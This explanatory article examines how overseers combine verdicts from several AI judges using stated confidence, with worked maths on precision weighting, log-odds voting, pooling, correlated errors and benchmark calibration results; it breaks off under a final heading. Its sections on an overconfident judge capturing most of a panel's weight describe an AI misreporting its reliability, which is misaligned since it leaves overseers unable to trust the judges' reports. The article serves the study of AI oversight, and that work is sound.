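# Should overseers trust the most confident of several AI judges?

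## AI judges, their confidence and the overseer's choice

Developers use AI judges to grade the outputs of other AI systems, such as essays, proofs or code, because human grading is slow and expensive, and on hard tasks people may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. An AI judge returns a verdict or a score. Any single judge makes mistakes, so the overseer (the person or system that turns the grades into one decision) often consults several. Many judges also report how sure they are of their verdicts, which is called their stated confidence. When judges disagree, overseers commonly give more weight to the more confident ones or follow only the most confident one.

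Suppose three AI judges grade the same answer to a question about a drug dose. Two approve it, with 60% and 65% confidence, and the third rejects it with 98% confidence. A majority vote would accept the answer, but an overseer who trusts the most confident judge would reject it. The third judge may have caught an error the others missed, or it may report 98% confidence in nearly all its verdicts. The overseer can't tell which from these three numbers alone.

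### What happens to the verdict

How much harm a wrong decision does depends on what the verdict is used for. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training language models, people compare pairs of answers and a developer trains a reward model on their choices. The reward model gives any answer a score r. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer answer y to answer z with probability 1 / (1 + exp(r(z) − r(y))), so if y scores one point higher than z, people pick y about 73% of the time. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

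A reward model ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. Its members usually differ in their random starting points and sometimes in the comparisons they learned from, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), which evaluates methods for measuring reward models' uncertainty. The overseer here is software that merges the scores into one reward for each answer the language model tries. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used three merging rules: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty where the members disagree. None of these rules uses anything a member reports about its own reliability.

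In a panel, several general-purpose language models each follow written instructions to grade the same item, often by picking the better of two answers. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) lists the main uses of such judges as providing reward signals for training and rankings that inform which model a company deploys. An overseer can also use the judges' confidence to sort verdicts, accepting the sure ones automatically and sending the doubtful ones to a person or a more expensive judge.

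In debate, AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge, which is usually a weaker model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one Gemini model act as both a solver, which answered mathematics problems, and a critic of the solutions. A smaller Gemini model, which the training left unchanged, ruled on each solution eight times. Each side's reward was its share of the rulings, so if six of the eight favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

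Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that when a verdict serves as a reward, approving a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. The first error teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward. By that reasoning, the overseer should consider the lone rejection in the dosage case even if it is probably mistaken.

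Most debate experiments use one judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had three or seven judges assess the same debate. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100 before reading the debate and again after. The experimenters combined the later verdicts by simple majority or by a vote weighted by confidence.

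### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to measure a judge's confidence is to ask the judge for it. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, told each judge to choose one of two outputs, give a confidence score from 0 to 100 and explain the choice. In a variant from *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model first answers a question, then sees the question again with its own full response and rates the chance that the response is correct.

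A judge's stated confidence depends on the prompt as well as the model. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) added a warning to the prompt that the judge had been overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue for both "True" and "False" before concluding. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 11.2 to 4.4 percentage points. If two judges are given different prompts, a difference in their stated confidence may therefore come from the prompts.

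Another method is to run the same judge repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of words, and count its verdicts. Tian and colleagues made ten requests per item, took the majority verdict and used its share as the confidence, so eight votes out of ten gave 80%. Radharapu and colleagues estimate that methods of this kind typically use 10 to 20 times as much computing as a single run. The count measures consistency, so a judge with a fixed preference for longer answers may pick the longer one all ten times and be given a confidence of 100%.

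The overseer can also read the judge's token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and before each one it computes a number, called a logit, for every token it could write next. Where the judge is about to write "A" or "B", the overseer takes the two logits, a and b, and converts them into a probability:

p(A) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Logits of 3 and 1 give 88% for A. The confidence is the larger of the two probabilities, and it requires no extra run.

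Access to these numbers has been shrinking. Hsiao's survey of commercial models, which runs to March 2026, found that Anthropic's Claude had never provided them and that Google had withdrawn them with Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned them only in some configurations, and for at most five candidate tokens, down from twenty in earlier models.

Even when a judge's confidence scores are available, they can be uninformative. In *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini wrote an analysis and a verdict in a structured format, and the probability of the verdict token exceeded 0.999 on at least 99.4% of items. A likely reason is that the analysis, right or wrong, has already settled which word comes next. On three open Qwen models, the probabilities tended to be higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones.

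Radharapu and colleagues trained a simple linear model, called a probe, to predict from a judge's internal activations whether its verdict was correct. An overseer with access to those activations could also use such a probe. Training it requires past verdicts on questions with known answers, so its output partly reflects the judge's track record.

Ordinary reward models return a score with no measure of confidence. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, built a reward model with several output heads on a shared base. Each head predicts the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve over possible rewards, and a narrower curve indicates more confidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) converts the width of a predicted interval into a variance.

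The meaning of a narrow curve is open to dispute. Yan and colleagues read the standard deviation as the head's confidence in its score. *RewardUQ* classifies predicted variances of this kind as estimates of noise in the preferences themselves, rather than of what the model has yet to learn. The difference matters for an answer unlike anything in the training data, because a model may predict little noise there and still be badly wrong.

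### Confidence and disagreement

Disagreement is the spread of scores between judges. It can be large when every judge is sure, and small when none is:

- Scores of 4.0, 0.5 and −3.0, each with a stated standard deviation of 0.1: sure judges, wide disagreement.
- Scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, each with a stated standard deviation of 3.0: unsure judges, close agreement.

A system that penalises disagreement would mark down an answer whose judges are confident but disagree, and barely change the score of one whose judges agree but are unsure. A system that penalises stated uncertainty would do the reverse. Agreement is weak evidence that the judges are right when they make the same mistakes, a problem that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured in panels of language models.

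### Calibration and discrimination

A judge's confidence can be good in two separate respects. Calibration means that the numbers match the frequencies: of the verdicts given at 80%, 80% are right. Discrimination means that the judge is surer when it is right than when it is wrong, whatever numbers it uses. Two invented judges, each with seven right verdicts out of ten, show the difference:

- Judge A states 70% every time: perfect calibration, no discrimination.
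- Judge B states 99% on its seven right verdicts and 95% on its three wrong ones: poor calibration, perfect discrimination.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts verdicts into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of verdicts:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

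Here nₘ is the number of verdicts in bin m and n is the total. Judge A's ECE is 0. With bins ten percentage points wide, all of Judge B's verdicts fall in the top bin, where average confidence is 97.8% and accuracy is 70%, so its ECE is 0.278. Narrower bins that separate the verdicts at 95% confidence from those at 99% would give 0.292, so ECE figures are comparable only when the binning is the same.

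A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Judge A scores 0.5, which is chance level, and Judge B scores 1.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well a judge's confidence separates easy cases from hard ones. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Judge A scores 0.21. Judge B scores 0.271, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to split the score: a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a term that depends only on the overall success rate. That last term is 0.21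 for both judges. Judge A's penalty and credit are both zero, while Judge B's penalty of 0.271 outweighs its credit of 0.21.

If both judges sit on one panel, Judge B is more confident than Judge A on every item, because even B's lowest figure is 95%. An overseer who follows the more confident judge will therefore accept all three of B's mistakes. With a record of past results, the overseer could learn to treat a 95% from B as a warning, and B would then be an excellent judge. An overseer can often correct poor calibration this way, but can't supply the discrimination that A lacks, since A reports 70% on every item.

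### The overseer's options

The dosage case can be put in the form of scores, with anything above zero counting as acceptable. Suppose the approving judges give 0.25 and 0.39, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the rejecting judge gives −0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.2. On bell curves these figures correspond to the original 60%, 65% and 98%. The overseer can combine them in several ways:

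- Equal weights. A majority vote accepts the answer, two to one, and so does the average score, barely, at 0.08. Averaging the three probabilities that the answer is acceptable (60%, 65% and 2%) gives 42%, a rejection. Confidence can thus sway the outcome even when every judge counts the same.
- Precision weighting. Each judge's weight is one over its stated variance, which gives weights of 1, 1 and 25 and an average of −0.36, a clear rejection. The formula is optimal if the judges' errors are independent and unbiased and the stated variances are true. Panels that return verdicts without scores often use a looser relative, the confidence-weighted vote, which adds up the confidence on each side. Here that vote accepts the answer, by 1.25 to 0.98.
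- The maximum-confidence rule. The overseer follows the 98% judge and rejects. Yan and colleagues built this rule into training: the head with the smallest standard deviation supplies the main reward, which they then balance against a worst case over all the heads.
- Track-record weights. The overseer ignores what the judges report about themselves and weights them by past accuracy. If the approving judges have each been right 80% of the time and the rejecting judge 60%, the answer passes by 1.6 to 0.6. This option requires past items with known answers, and those are scarcest on the tasks where people most need help with grading.
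- Scored or staked confidence. The overseer keeps using the judges' own figures but attaches a cost to error. Under the Brier score a wrong verdict at 98% costs 0.96, against 0.36 for a wrong verdict at 60%. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a judge gets its best expected result by reporting its true belief. A wager goes further, because the size of the stake sets both the judge's influence on the verdict and the amount it can lose. Either device can change a judge's reports only if the result feeds back into its training or its later influence.

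## When weighting judges by confidence is the best rule

In the dosage case, precision weighting gave the most confident judge 25 times the weight of each of the others. Statisticians use the same formula to combine readings from instruments of different quality. No other weighted average of those readings has a smaller expected error, provided the errors meet certain assumptions.

### Averaging scores

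Suppose an answer has true quality q, and judge i gives it the score q + eᵢ, where eᵢ is the judge's error. This assumes that all the judges use the same scale. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) use separate data to rescale each judge's scores before combining them, and warn that converting scores to ranks does not by itself make them suitable for adding. The overseer picks weights wᵢ that sum to 1 and takes the weighted average, whose error is Σ wᵢeᵢ.

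If the judges are unbiased, meaning that each judge's errors average out to zero, the combined score is right on average whatever the weights. The overseer then only has to choose the weights that minimize the score's error variance, which is its average squared error.

Assume also that the errors are independent, so that one judge's mistake carries no information about another's. The cross terms then vanish, and the variance of the combined score is

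V = Σ wᵢ²σᵢ²

where σᵢ² is judge i's own error variance. The last assumption is that the overseer knows these variances. Moving a small amount of weight δ from judge i to judge j changes V by about 2δ(wⱼσⱼ² − wᵢσᵢ²). At the minimum no such move can help, so wᵢσᵢ² must be the same for every judge, which makes each weight proportional to one over the variance:

wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ(1/σⱼ²), with V = 1 / Σⱼ(1/σⱼ²)

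Every extra judge adds a positive term to the last sum, so even a very noisy judge improves the result a little. Under these assumptions, the maximum-confidence rule is the best way to combine scores only if one judge makes no errors.

Bias adds the most error when the biased judge is also consistent. Suppose one judge is unbiased with variance 1, and another has variance 0.25 but scores a certain kind of answer 1.5 points too high. Precision weighting gives the biased judge 80% of the weight, and the average squared error on those answers is 1.64. The error would be 1 with the unbiased judge alone and 0.88 with equal weights. An overseer that knew of the bias could subtract 1.5 points from the biased judge's scores and reduce the error to 0.2, but the stated variance of 0.25 doesn't reveal the bias.

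### Three judges and one false claim

Judges A, B and C have independent, unbiased errors with true standard deviations of 1, 1 and 2, so their variances are 1, 1 and 4. Weighting each judge by its true precision (1/variance) gives weights in the ratio 1 : 1 : 0.25, or 44%, 44% and 11%, and a combined variance of 1/2.25 = 0.44. Equal weights give a variance of (1 + 1 + 4)/9 = 0.67, and dropping C gives 0.50.

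Now let C claim a standard deviation of 0.5. Its stated variance is 0.25, its stated precision is 4, and it gets 4/6 of the weight, leaving 1/6 each for A and B. The actual variance is

(1/6)² × 1 + (1/6)² × 1 + (4/6)² × 4 = 1.83

The panel's formula gives a variance of 1/6, or about 0.17, which is one-eleventh of the actual variance. An overseer who followed C alone would do worse, with a variance of 4.

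| C's stated standard deviation | C's weight | Variance the panel reports | Actual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (true) | 11% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | 18% | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.17 | 1.83 |
| 0.25 | 89% | 0.06 | 3.17 |

Precision weighting does worse than equal weighting when C claims a standard deviation below 1. If t is C's stated precision, the actual variance of the weighted average is (2 + 4t²)/(2 + t)². Setting this equal to 2/3, the variance under equal weights, gives 5t² − 4t − 1 = 0, whose only positive solution is t = 1. At that point C claims to be as good as A and B, so all three get equal weight. If C claims a smaller standard deviation, the worst judge gets the most weight. Below about 0.76, the overseer would do better to use A or B alone.

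C does little harm by exaggerating its uncertainty. However large a standard deviation it reports, the worst outcome is that its estimate gets no weight, which raises the variance from 0.44 to 0.50. Overstating its confidence can raise the variance almost to 4.

The false claim also changes decisions. Suppose A scores an answer at 1.0, B at 0.6 and C at −2.0, and any score above zero is acceptable. With honest weights, the combined score is 0.49, and the overseer accepts the answer. If C claims a standard deviation of 0.5, the combined score falls to −1.07, with a reported standard deviation of 0.41. The overseer then rejects an answer that is probably acceptable, and the rejection looks very safe.

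The overseer could detect C's overconfidence by comparing the judges' scores over many items, without knowing any right answers. If C's claim were true, the difference between A's and C's scores would have a variance of 1.25, but it is actually 5. The difference between B's and C's scores also has a variance of 5, and the difference between A's and B's has a variance of 2, so C's own variance is (5 + 5 − 2)/2 = 4. This calculation assumes that the judges' errors are independent, because an error that all three share cancels out of every difference.

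### Yes-or-no verdicts

When a judge returns only a verdict, what matters is its probability p of being right. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied groups whose members share a goal but differ in their ability to find the right course of action. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, restate the resulting rule with its assumptions: the judges err independently, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and the overseer knows each p. The simple model also assumes that each judge is equally accurate whichever answer is correct.

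By Bayes' rule, each approval multiplies the odds that the answer is acceptable by p/(1 − p), and each rejection divides the odds by the same factor. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

L = Σ xᵢ ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

Here xᵢ is +1 for an approval and −1 for a rejection. The overseer accepts when L is above zero. No rule can make fewer errors on average, because this one chooses the more likely answer for every pattern of votes.

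The weight ln(p/(1 − p)) is the log-odds of the judge being right. It is 0 for a judge that is right half the time, 0.41 at 60%, 2.20 at 90% and 3.89 at 98%. A 90% judge therefore outweighs five 60% judges that disagree with it, but not six. A judge that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its approval counts as a reason to reject.

The gain from a weighted vote depends on the panel. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider five members with accuracies of 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60%. Either of the best members alone is right 90% of the time, a simple majority 87.7%, and the log-odds vote 92.7%. Under the log-odds vote, the two strong members decide whenever they agree, and the three weak ones break the tie when they don't.

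When three judges have accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, the best rule is to follow the 70% judge and ignore the others, because its weight of 0.85 exceeds their combined weight of 0.61 (0.20 plus 0.41). A simple majority would be right only 67.3% of the time. If the weakest judge improves to 65%, the two less accurate judges together outweigh the best one, and a simple majority becomes the best rule, with an accuracy of 71.9%. With only two judges, both better than chance, the overseer should follow the better one, as *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) illustrates.

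The maximum-confidence rule can be exactly right for verdicts, though never for independent scores, because a vote matters only if it can change the outcome, while even a (small) shift in the average can make a score matter. The rule is right when the most confident judge's log-odds exceed the sum of all the others', but only if each judge's stated confidence is its true probability of being right.

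This also explains why the confidence-weighted vote accepted the answer in the dosage case. That vote gives a judge who is 98% confident only 1.6 times the weight of one who is 60% confident, while log-odds would give nearly ten times the weight. If the three reports are calibrated and independent, L is 0.41 + 0.62 − 3.89 = −2.87, and the answer has about a 5% chance of being acceptable.

The overseer can use the same sum when one kind of error is more harmful than the other. If a wrong approval does nine times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the overseer should accept only when L exceeds ln 9, or 2.20, but the judges' weights stay the same. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) covers the general problem, in which the best rule depends on the decision maker's preferences as well as the advisers' competence.

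*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives the weight ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)) for a judge who chooses among K options and is correct with probability p. A judge who picks correctly 40% of the time among four options gets a weight of ln 2, or 0.69. With two options, the same accuracy would give a negative weight. The formula suits judges whose mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options.

Calculating any of these weights requires knowing p, the judge's accuracy. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) applies the log-odds rule to ensembles of language models, weighting each model by the log-odds of its accuracy. Berend and Kontorovich show that when the accuracies are unknown, no single rule is best for every set of accuracies the judges might have.

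### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

If judges report the probability that an answer is acceptable, the overseer can also choose between linear and logarithmic pooling. Linear pooling averages the probabilities, while logarithmic pooling averages the log-odds, ln(r/(1 − r)) for a report r, and converts the result back into a probability.

If three judges report probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01, the linear pool is 1.21/3, or about 0.40. The logarithmic pool averages their log-odds of 0.41, 0.41 and −4.60 to get −1.26, which converts to a probability of about 0.22. If the last judge lowers its report to 0.0001, the linear pool stays at about 0.40 but the logarithmic pool falls to about 0.06. A report of exactly zero would force the logarithmic pool to zero whatever the other judges reported.

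The choice between linear and logarithmic pooling depends on whether a very low probability reflects strong evidence. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines a monster under one of three beds. One expert checks the first bed and another the second, and neither sees a monster. Each gives almost no probability to the bed it checked and splits the rest evenly. The linear pool puts only 50% on the third bed, and the logarithmic pool about 95%. The linear pool loses most of what the experts learned, but it limits the harm from a judge who is certain for no good reason, because one judge in an equally weighted panel of three can move the pooled probability by at most about 33 percentage points.

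Unlike either pool, the optimal rule derived for verdicts adds log-odds instead of averaging them. Adding the log-odds of the reports above gives −3.78, or a probability of 0.02. Whether to add or average depends on how much evidence the judges share. In Neyman's example, a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. An expert who has seen one toss land heads should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The combined answer from two experts is still 2/3 if they saw the same toss, but rises to 3/4 if they saw different tosses that both landed heads.

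Adding log-odds in that last case would give 4/5, which is too high. The two tosses are independent given the coin's bias, but adding log-odds requires them to be independent given the result of the next toss. In practice, evidence usually overlaps somewhat, and Neyman cites work in which weights totalling 2, between averaging and adding, did well on real forecasts. For the reports of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01, those weights give 0.07. An overseer can therefore conclude anything from 0.40 to 0.02 from the same three reports, depending on how they believe the judges reached them.

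Adding the judges' log-odds also gives the wrong answer when each report already includes the same base rate. Suppose 90% of answers are acceptable, and three judges who have found nothing unusual all report 90%. Adding their log-odds gives 99.9%, although none of them has contributed any evidence. The overseer has to subtract the log-odds of the base rate from those of each report, add up the remainders, and then add the log-odds of the base rate back once.

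### Judges that make the same mistakes

If errors are correlated, the variance of the average includes a term for every pair of judges. The overseer then needs the covariance matrix Σ, which has each judge's variance on the diagonal and the covariances between judges elsewhere. With **1** standing for a column of ones, the best weights are

w = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**)

Bates and Granger found the weights that minimize the variance of the combined error for two forecasts in 1969, and Newbold and Granger extended the result to more forecasts in 1974, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research. With these weights, the combined error has the same covariance with every judge's error. When the judges' errors are uncorrelated, so that Σ has zeros off the diagonal, the formula reduces to precision weighting, which weights each judge in proportion to the inverse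 of its error variance.

A precise judge can deserve no weight. Suppose judges A and B have independent errors, each with variance 1, and C's error has variance 0.6 and a covariance of 0.5 with each of theirs. Precision weighting would give C, the most precise of the three, 45% of the weight, but the optimal weights are ½ for A, ½ for B and 0 for C. C's error behaves like the average of A's and B's errors plus independent noise, so C adds no information for an overseer who already has A and B.

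The weight can even be negative. Keep A and B, but give C a variance of 0.8 and a covariance of 0.6 with each:

| Rule | Weights on A, B, C | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Follow C alone | 0, 0, 1 | 0.80 |
| Precision weights | 0.31, 0.31, 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Average A and B | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 |
| Optimal weights | 1, 1, −1 | 0.40 |

C's error is now 0.6 times the sum of A's and B's errors, plus a little noise. Adding A's and B's scores and subtracting C's leaves only 0.4 times that sum, plus the noise. C's score is useful here because it measures the errors in the other two, so it should get a negative weight even though C is the most confident judge and reports its variance truthfully.

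*Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) shows that, with two judges, the noisier forecast gets a negative weight when the correlation between the forecasts exceeds the better one's standard deviation divided by the noisier one's. This typically happens when both forecasts err in the same direction, so the truth lies outside the range between them and no average with positive weights can reach it.

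Such weights are sensitive to small estimation errors. When two judges have a correlation of 0.95 and the first has a standard deviation of 1, the first judge's weight is 1.38 if the overseer estimates the second's standard deviation at 1.1, but −0.45 if the estimate is 0.9. Radchenko and colleagues find that setting negative weights to zero often helps because of this sensitivity, although zero is rarely the best cut-off. With a better cut-off, their combination of European Central Bank survey forecasts beat equal weights by more than 10% for inflation.

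Many forecasters therefore ignore correlations. *Forecast combinations* reports large comparisons in which weights that ignored them did better than weights that tried to include them, and describes the simple average as very hard to beat. Results for AI judges may differ. *JudgeMoE* (2026) compares ways of combining language-model judges, and the strongest pool with fixed weights took error covariances into account. The experimenters could estimate those covariances on a validation set, whereas economic forecasters often have only a short run of past quarters to learn from.

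Even when correlation leaves the weights alone, it affects how far the overseer can trust the result. If J judges all have variance σ² and the same correlation ρ with one another, equal weights are optimal, and Afrin and Shihab give the variance of their average as

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured a correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models on one task. For nine judges with that correlation and an error variance of 1 each, the variance of their average is 0.46. Precision weighting would give 0.11 because it assumes the errors are independent. The panel's combined estimate would therefore be overconfident even if every judge stated its own uncertainty perfectly.

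Majority voting may also stop being the best rule when voters' errors depend on one another. Shapley and Grofman describe three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. The other two are each right 80% of the time. If all three agree, they must all be wrong. Simple majority therefore succeeds 64% of the time, while following the majority but reversing unanimous votes succeeds 68% of the time.

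### What stated confidence has to get right

These results justify weights based on the judges' true error variances or, when the judges give verdicts, on their true probabilities of being right. Stated confidence can substitute for these quantities only to the extent that it reflects them.

To get good precision weights, an overseer needs the ratios between the judges' stated variances to be right, but not the variances themselves. If A, B and C all claimed half their true standard deviations, every stated precision would be four times too high, but the weights would still be 44%, 44% and 11%. The panel's combined score would still be the best available, although its reported variance would be too small. The earlier example went wrong because C overstated its confidence while A and B did not.

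Confidence can also indicate how reliable a judge is on a particular item, which its average accuracy cannot. Suppose one judge has an error variance of 1 on easy items and 9 on hard ones, in equal numbers, and a second judge's variance is always 2. The best fixed weights give an average error variance of 1.43. If the first judge truthfully states its variance on each item, precision weighting lowers the average to 1.15. If it instead claims a variance of 1 on the hard items and 9 on the easy ones, the average rises to 2.80, about twice what the overseer would get with fixed weights.

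## How well confidence tracks accuracy

An overseer can use a judge's confidence to decide which of its verdicts to accept and which to recheck. This only requires good discrimination, meaning that the judge tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Weighting several judges against each other also requires 90% confidence from one judge to mean about the same as 90% from another. Many AI judges meet the first requirement on many tasks, but fewer meet the second, and a judge that meets it on one kind of item can fail on another.

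### Fourteen judges on the same 350 pairs

Tian and colleagues tested fourteen models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on JudgeBench, a benchmark of 350 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One answer in each pair is correct and the other contains a subtle error. When the experimenters asked the judges for their confidence directly, expected calibration error ranged from 12 percentage points for Qwen3-235B to 74 for Mistral-Nemo. Most of it was overconfidence. Five of the judges show the range:

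| Judge | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Verdicts above 90% confidence | Accuracy on those verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 | 38% | 83% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 60% | 31 | 59% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56% | 33 | 14% | 83% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 47 | 43% | 54% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 74 | 89% | 20% |

When the judges reported confidence above 90%, GPT-4.1 was right 83% of the time, Llama 54% and Mistral-Nemo 20%. A panel that weighted judges by stated confidence would give these reports roughly equal weight. Mistral-Nemo would also have the most influence over the whole test, because it reports confidence above 90% on nine pairs out of ten.

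The same figures show which judges are more accurate when they are more confident. GPT-4.1 was right 63% of the time overall and 83% of the time when it was most confident, so its confidence is informative even though it is too high. Mistral-Nemo was right about 20% of the time both overall and when it was most confident. Of the two most accurate judges, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, one was right on 88% of its most confident verdicts and the other on 91%, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which model.

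Other ways of measuring confidence didn't remove the problem. For nine of the fourteen judges, using the share of ten runs that gave the majority verdict produced a higher calibration error than asking the judge how confident it was. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in almost every run, so its average confidence was about 98% and its calibration error rose from 26 to 35 points. The experimenters also read token probabilities from eight of the models, and this method gave GPT-4.1 an error of 34 points. For DeepSeek-R1, both alternatives reduced the error from 12 points to 7.

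### What counts as a right verdict

Mistral-Nemo's 20% and GPT-4.1-nano's 27% are oddly low, because random guessing would get half the pairs right. The paper doesn't explain how it counted correct verdicts, but scores this low would be possible under a common method that shows each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and credits the judge only if it picks the correct answer both times. A judge that guesses at random would then score 25%, and one that always picks the first answer would score zero.

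Later results on the same 350 pairs fit this explanation. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 was right on 71.7% of pairs in a single order but only 58.3% in both orders, and GPT-4.1 mini on 64.0% and 52.3%. Tian and colleagues report 63.1% and 55.7% for the two models, both closer to the stricter count.

If the calibration error was computed with the stricter count, part of it comes from the counting. A judge that reports 90% confidence is rating a single verdict, but the stricter count also requires it to be right with the answers swapped. This can't explain all of Mistral-Nemo's error. Its accuracy on single verdicts would be at most 60%, even if it got one of the two verdicts right on every pair it didn't get right twice. Its average confidence was about 94%, so it would still be overconfident by at least 34 points.

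### Judges from 2026

Li and colleagues asked newer language models to state a probability for each allowed verdict. They also tested Jev, a cheap and fast model from the company TypeSafe that returns only such probabilities and writes no text. These are results from JudgeBench with each pair in one order:

| Judge | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1% | 2 | 0.907 |
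| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1% | 4 | 0.905 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 6 | 0.774 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 7 | 0.631 |
| Jev | 78.6% | 3 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.7% | 14 | 0.599 |

On this benchmark, the two OpenAI models at the top are close to calibrated, and their confidence tends to be higher when they are right, so an overseer could reasonably compare a 90% from one with a 90% from the other. But some of the improvement in calibration comes from accuracy alone. A judge that is right 93% of the time and always reports 95% confidence has a calibration error of only 2 points, yet its confidence doesn't help distinguish its correct verdicts from its errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro is closer to that case than GPT-6 is. It reported at least 90% confidence on 68% of its errors, compared with 25% for GPT-6.

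An overseer can find some of this false certainty without knowing which answer is right, by asking the judge to compare the same two answers again in the opposite order. If the verdict changes, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Li and colleagues did this on 1,850 pairs from JudgeBench and the easier RewardBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict on 77 pairs, and on 40 of them its first verdict had a confidence of at least 90%. GPT-6 changed its verdict on 23 pairs, and its first verdict never had a confidence that high. Averaging Gemini's probabilities over both orders raised its AUROC on these pairs from 0.817 to 0.905, as good as GPT-6's.

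On at least one task, newer models are about as well calibrated as older ones. Hsiao had ten leading models check whether texts were faithful to their sources, using an ordinary prompt that asked for a verdict and a confidence level. The average calibration error was 11.3 points for the five older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and 11.0 for the five newer ones, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With Hsiao's longer prompt, the average fell to 6.7 for the older models and 7.9 for the newer ones, and nearly all of the improvement came from the prompt's warning about overconfidence.

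### The same judge on different items

A judge's calibration on one task doesn't reliably predict its calibration on another. GPT-5.4 had a calibration error of only 4 points on JudgeBench. Li and colleagues also gave it 200 chatbot responses and asked whether each contained made-up facts, without providing a reference text. Its average confidence was 96%, but it agreed with the human labels only 56% of the time. Its confidence also no longer separated correct verdicts from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. Jev and GPT-4.1 mini did no better.

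Which of two judges deserves more trust can depend on the writing style of the answers they compare. The benchmark RM-Bench presents the same right and wrong answers in plainer and more elaborate versions. When the right answer was more elaborate, Jev was wrong on 1.8% of the verdicts it gave with at least 90% confidence, and GPT-6 on 3.9%. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, the rates were 10.0% for Jev and 4.9% for GPT-6. Converted to log-odds weights, these rates give Jev 4.0 and GPT-6 3.2 when the right answer is more elaborate, but Jev 2.2 and GPT-6 3.0 when the wrong one is. An overseer who sees only two confident reports can't tell which weights apply, and a single correction factor for each judge wouldn't solve this.

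The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides a judge's logits by a constant fitted on labelled examples. A constant above 1 lowers the judge's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Li and colleagues fitted a separate constant for Jev on each of three benchmarks, using 32 to 64 examples each. They got 0.65 for RewardBench, 2.15 for JudgeBench and 4.45 for HaluEval, which tests whether answers match the supplied evidence. On new items, the correction improved Jev's probabilities on HaluEval but made them worse on the other two.

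Faulty labels can also make a good judge look overconfident. On 240 HaluEval answers, GPT-6's calibration error was 12.3 points with the benchmark's own labels, and Jev's was 7.0. After human reviewers replaced 28 labels, GPT-6's error fell to 1.0 and Jev's to 1.7. The reviewers mainly checked answers on which a judge had disagreed with the label, so the corrected figures probably make both judges look better calibrated than they are. Still, an overseer who set weights from the original labels would have ranked the two judges in the wrong order.

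### Stated and internal confidence

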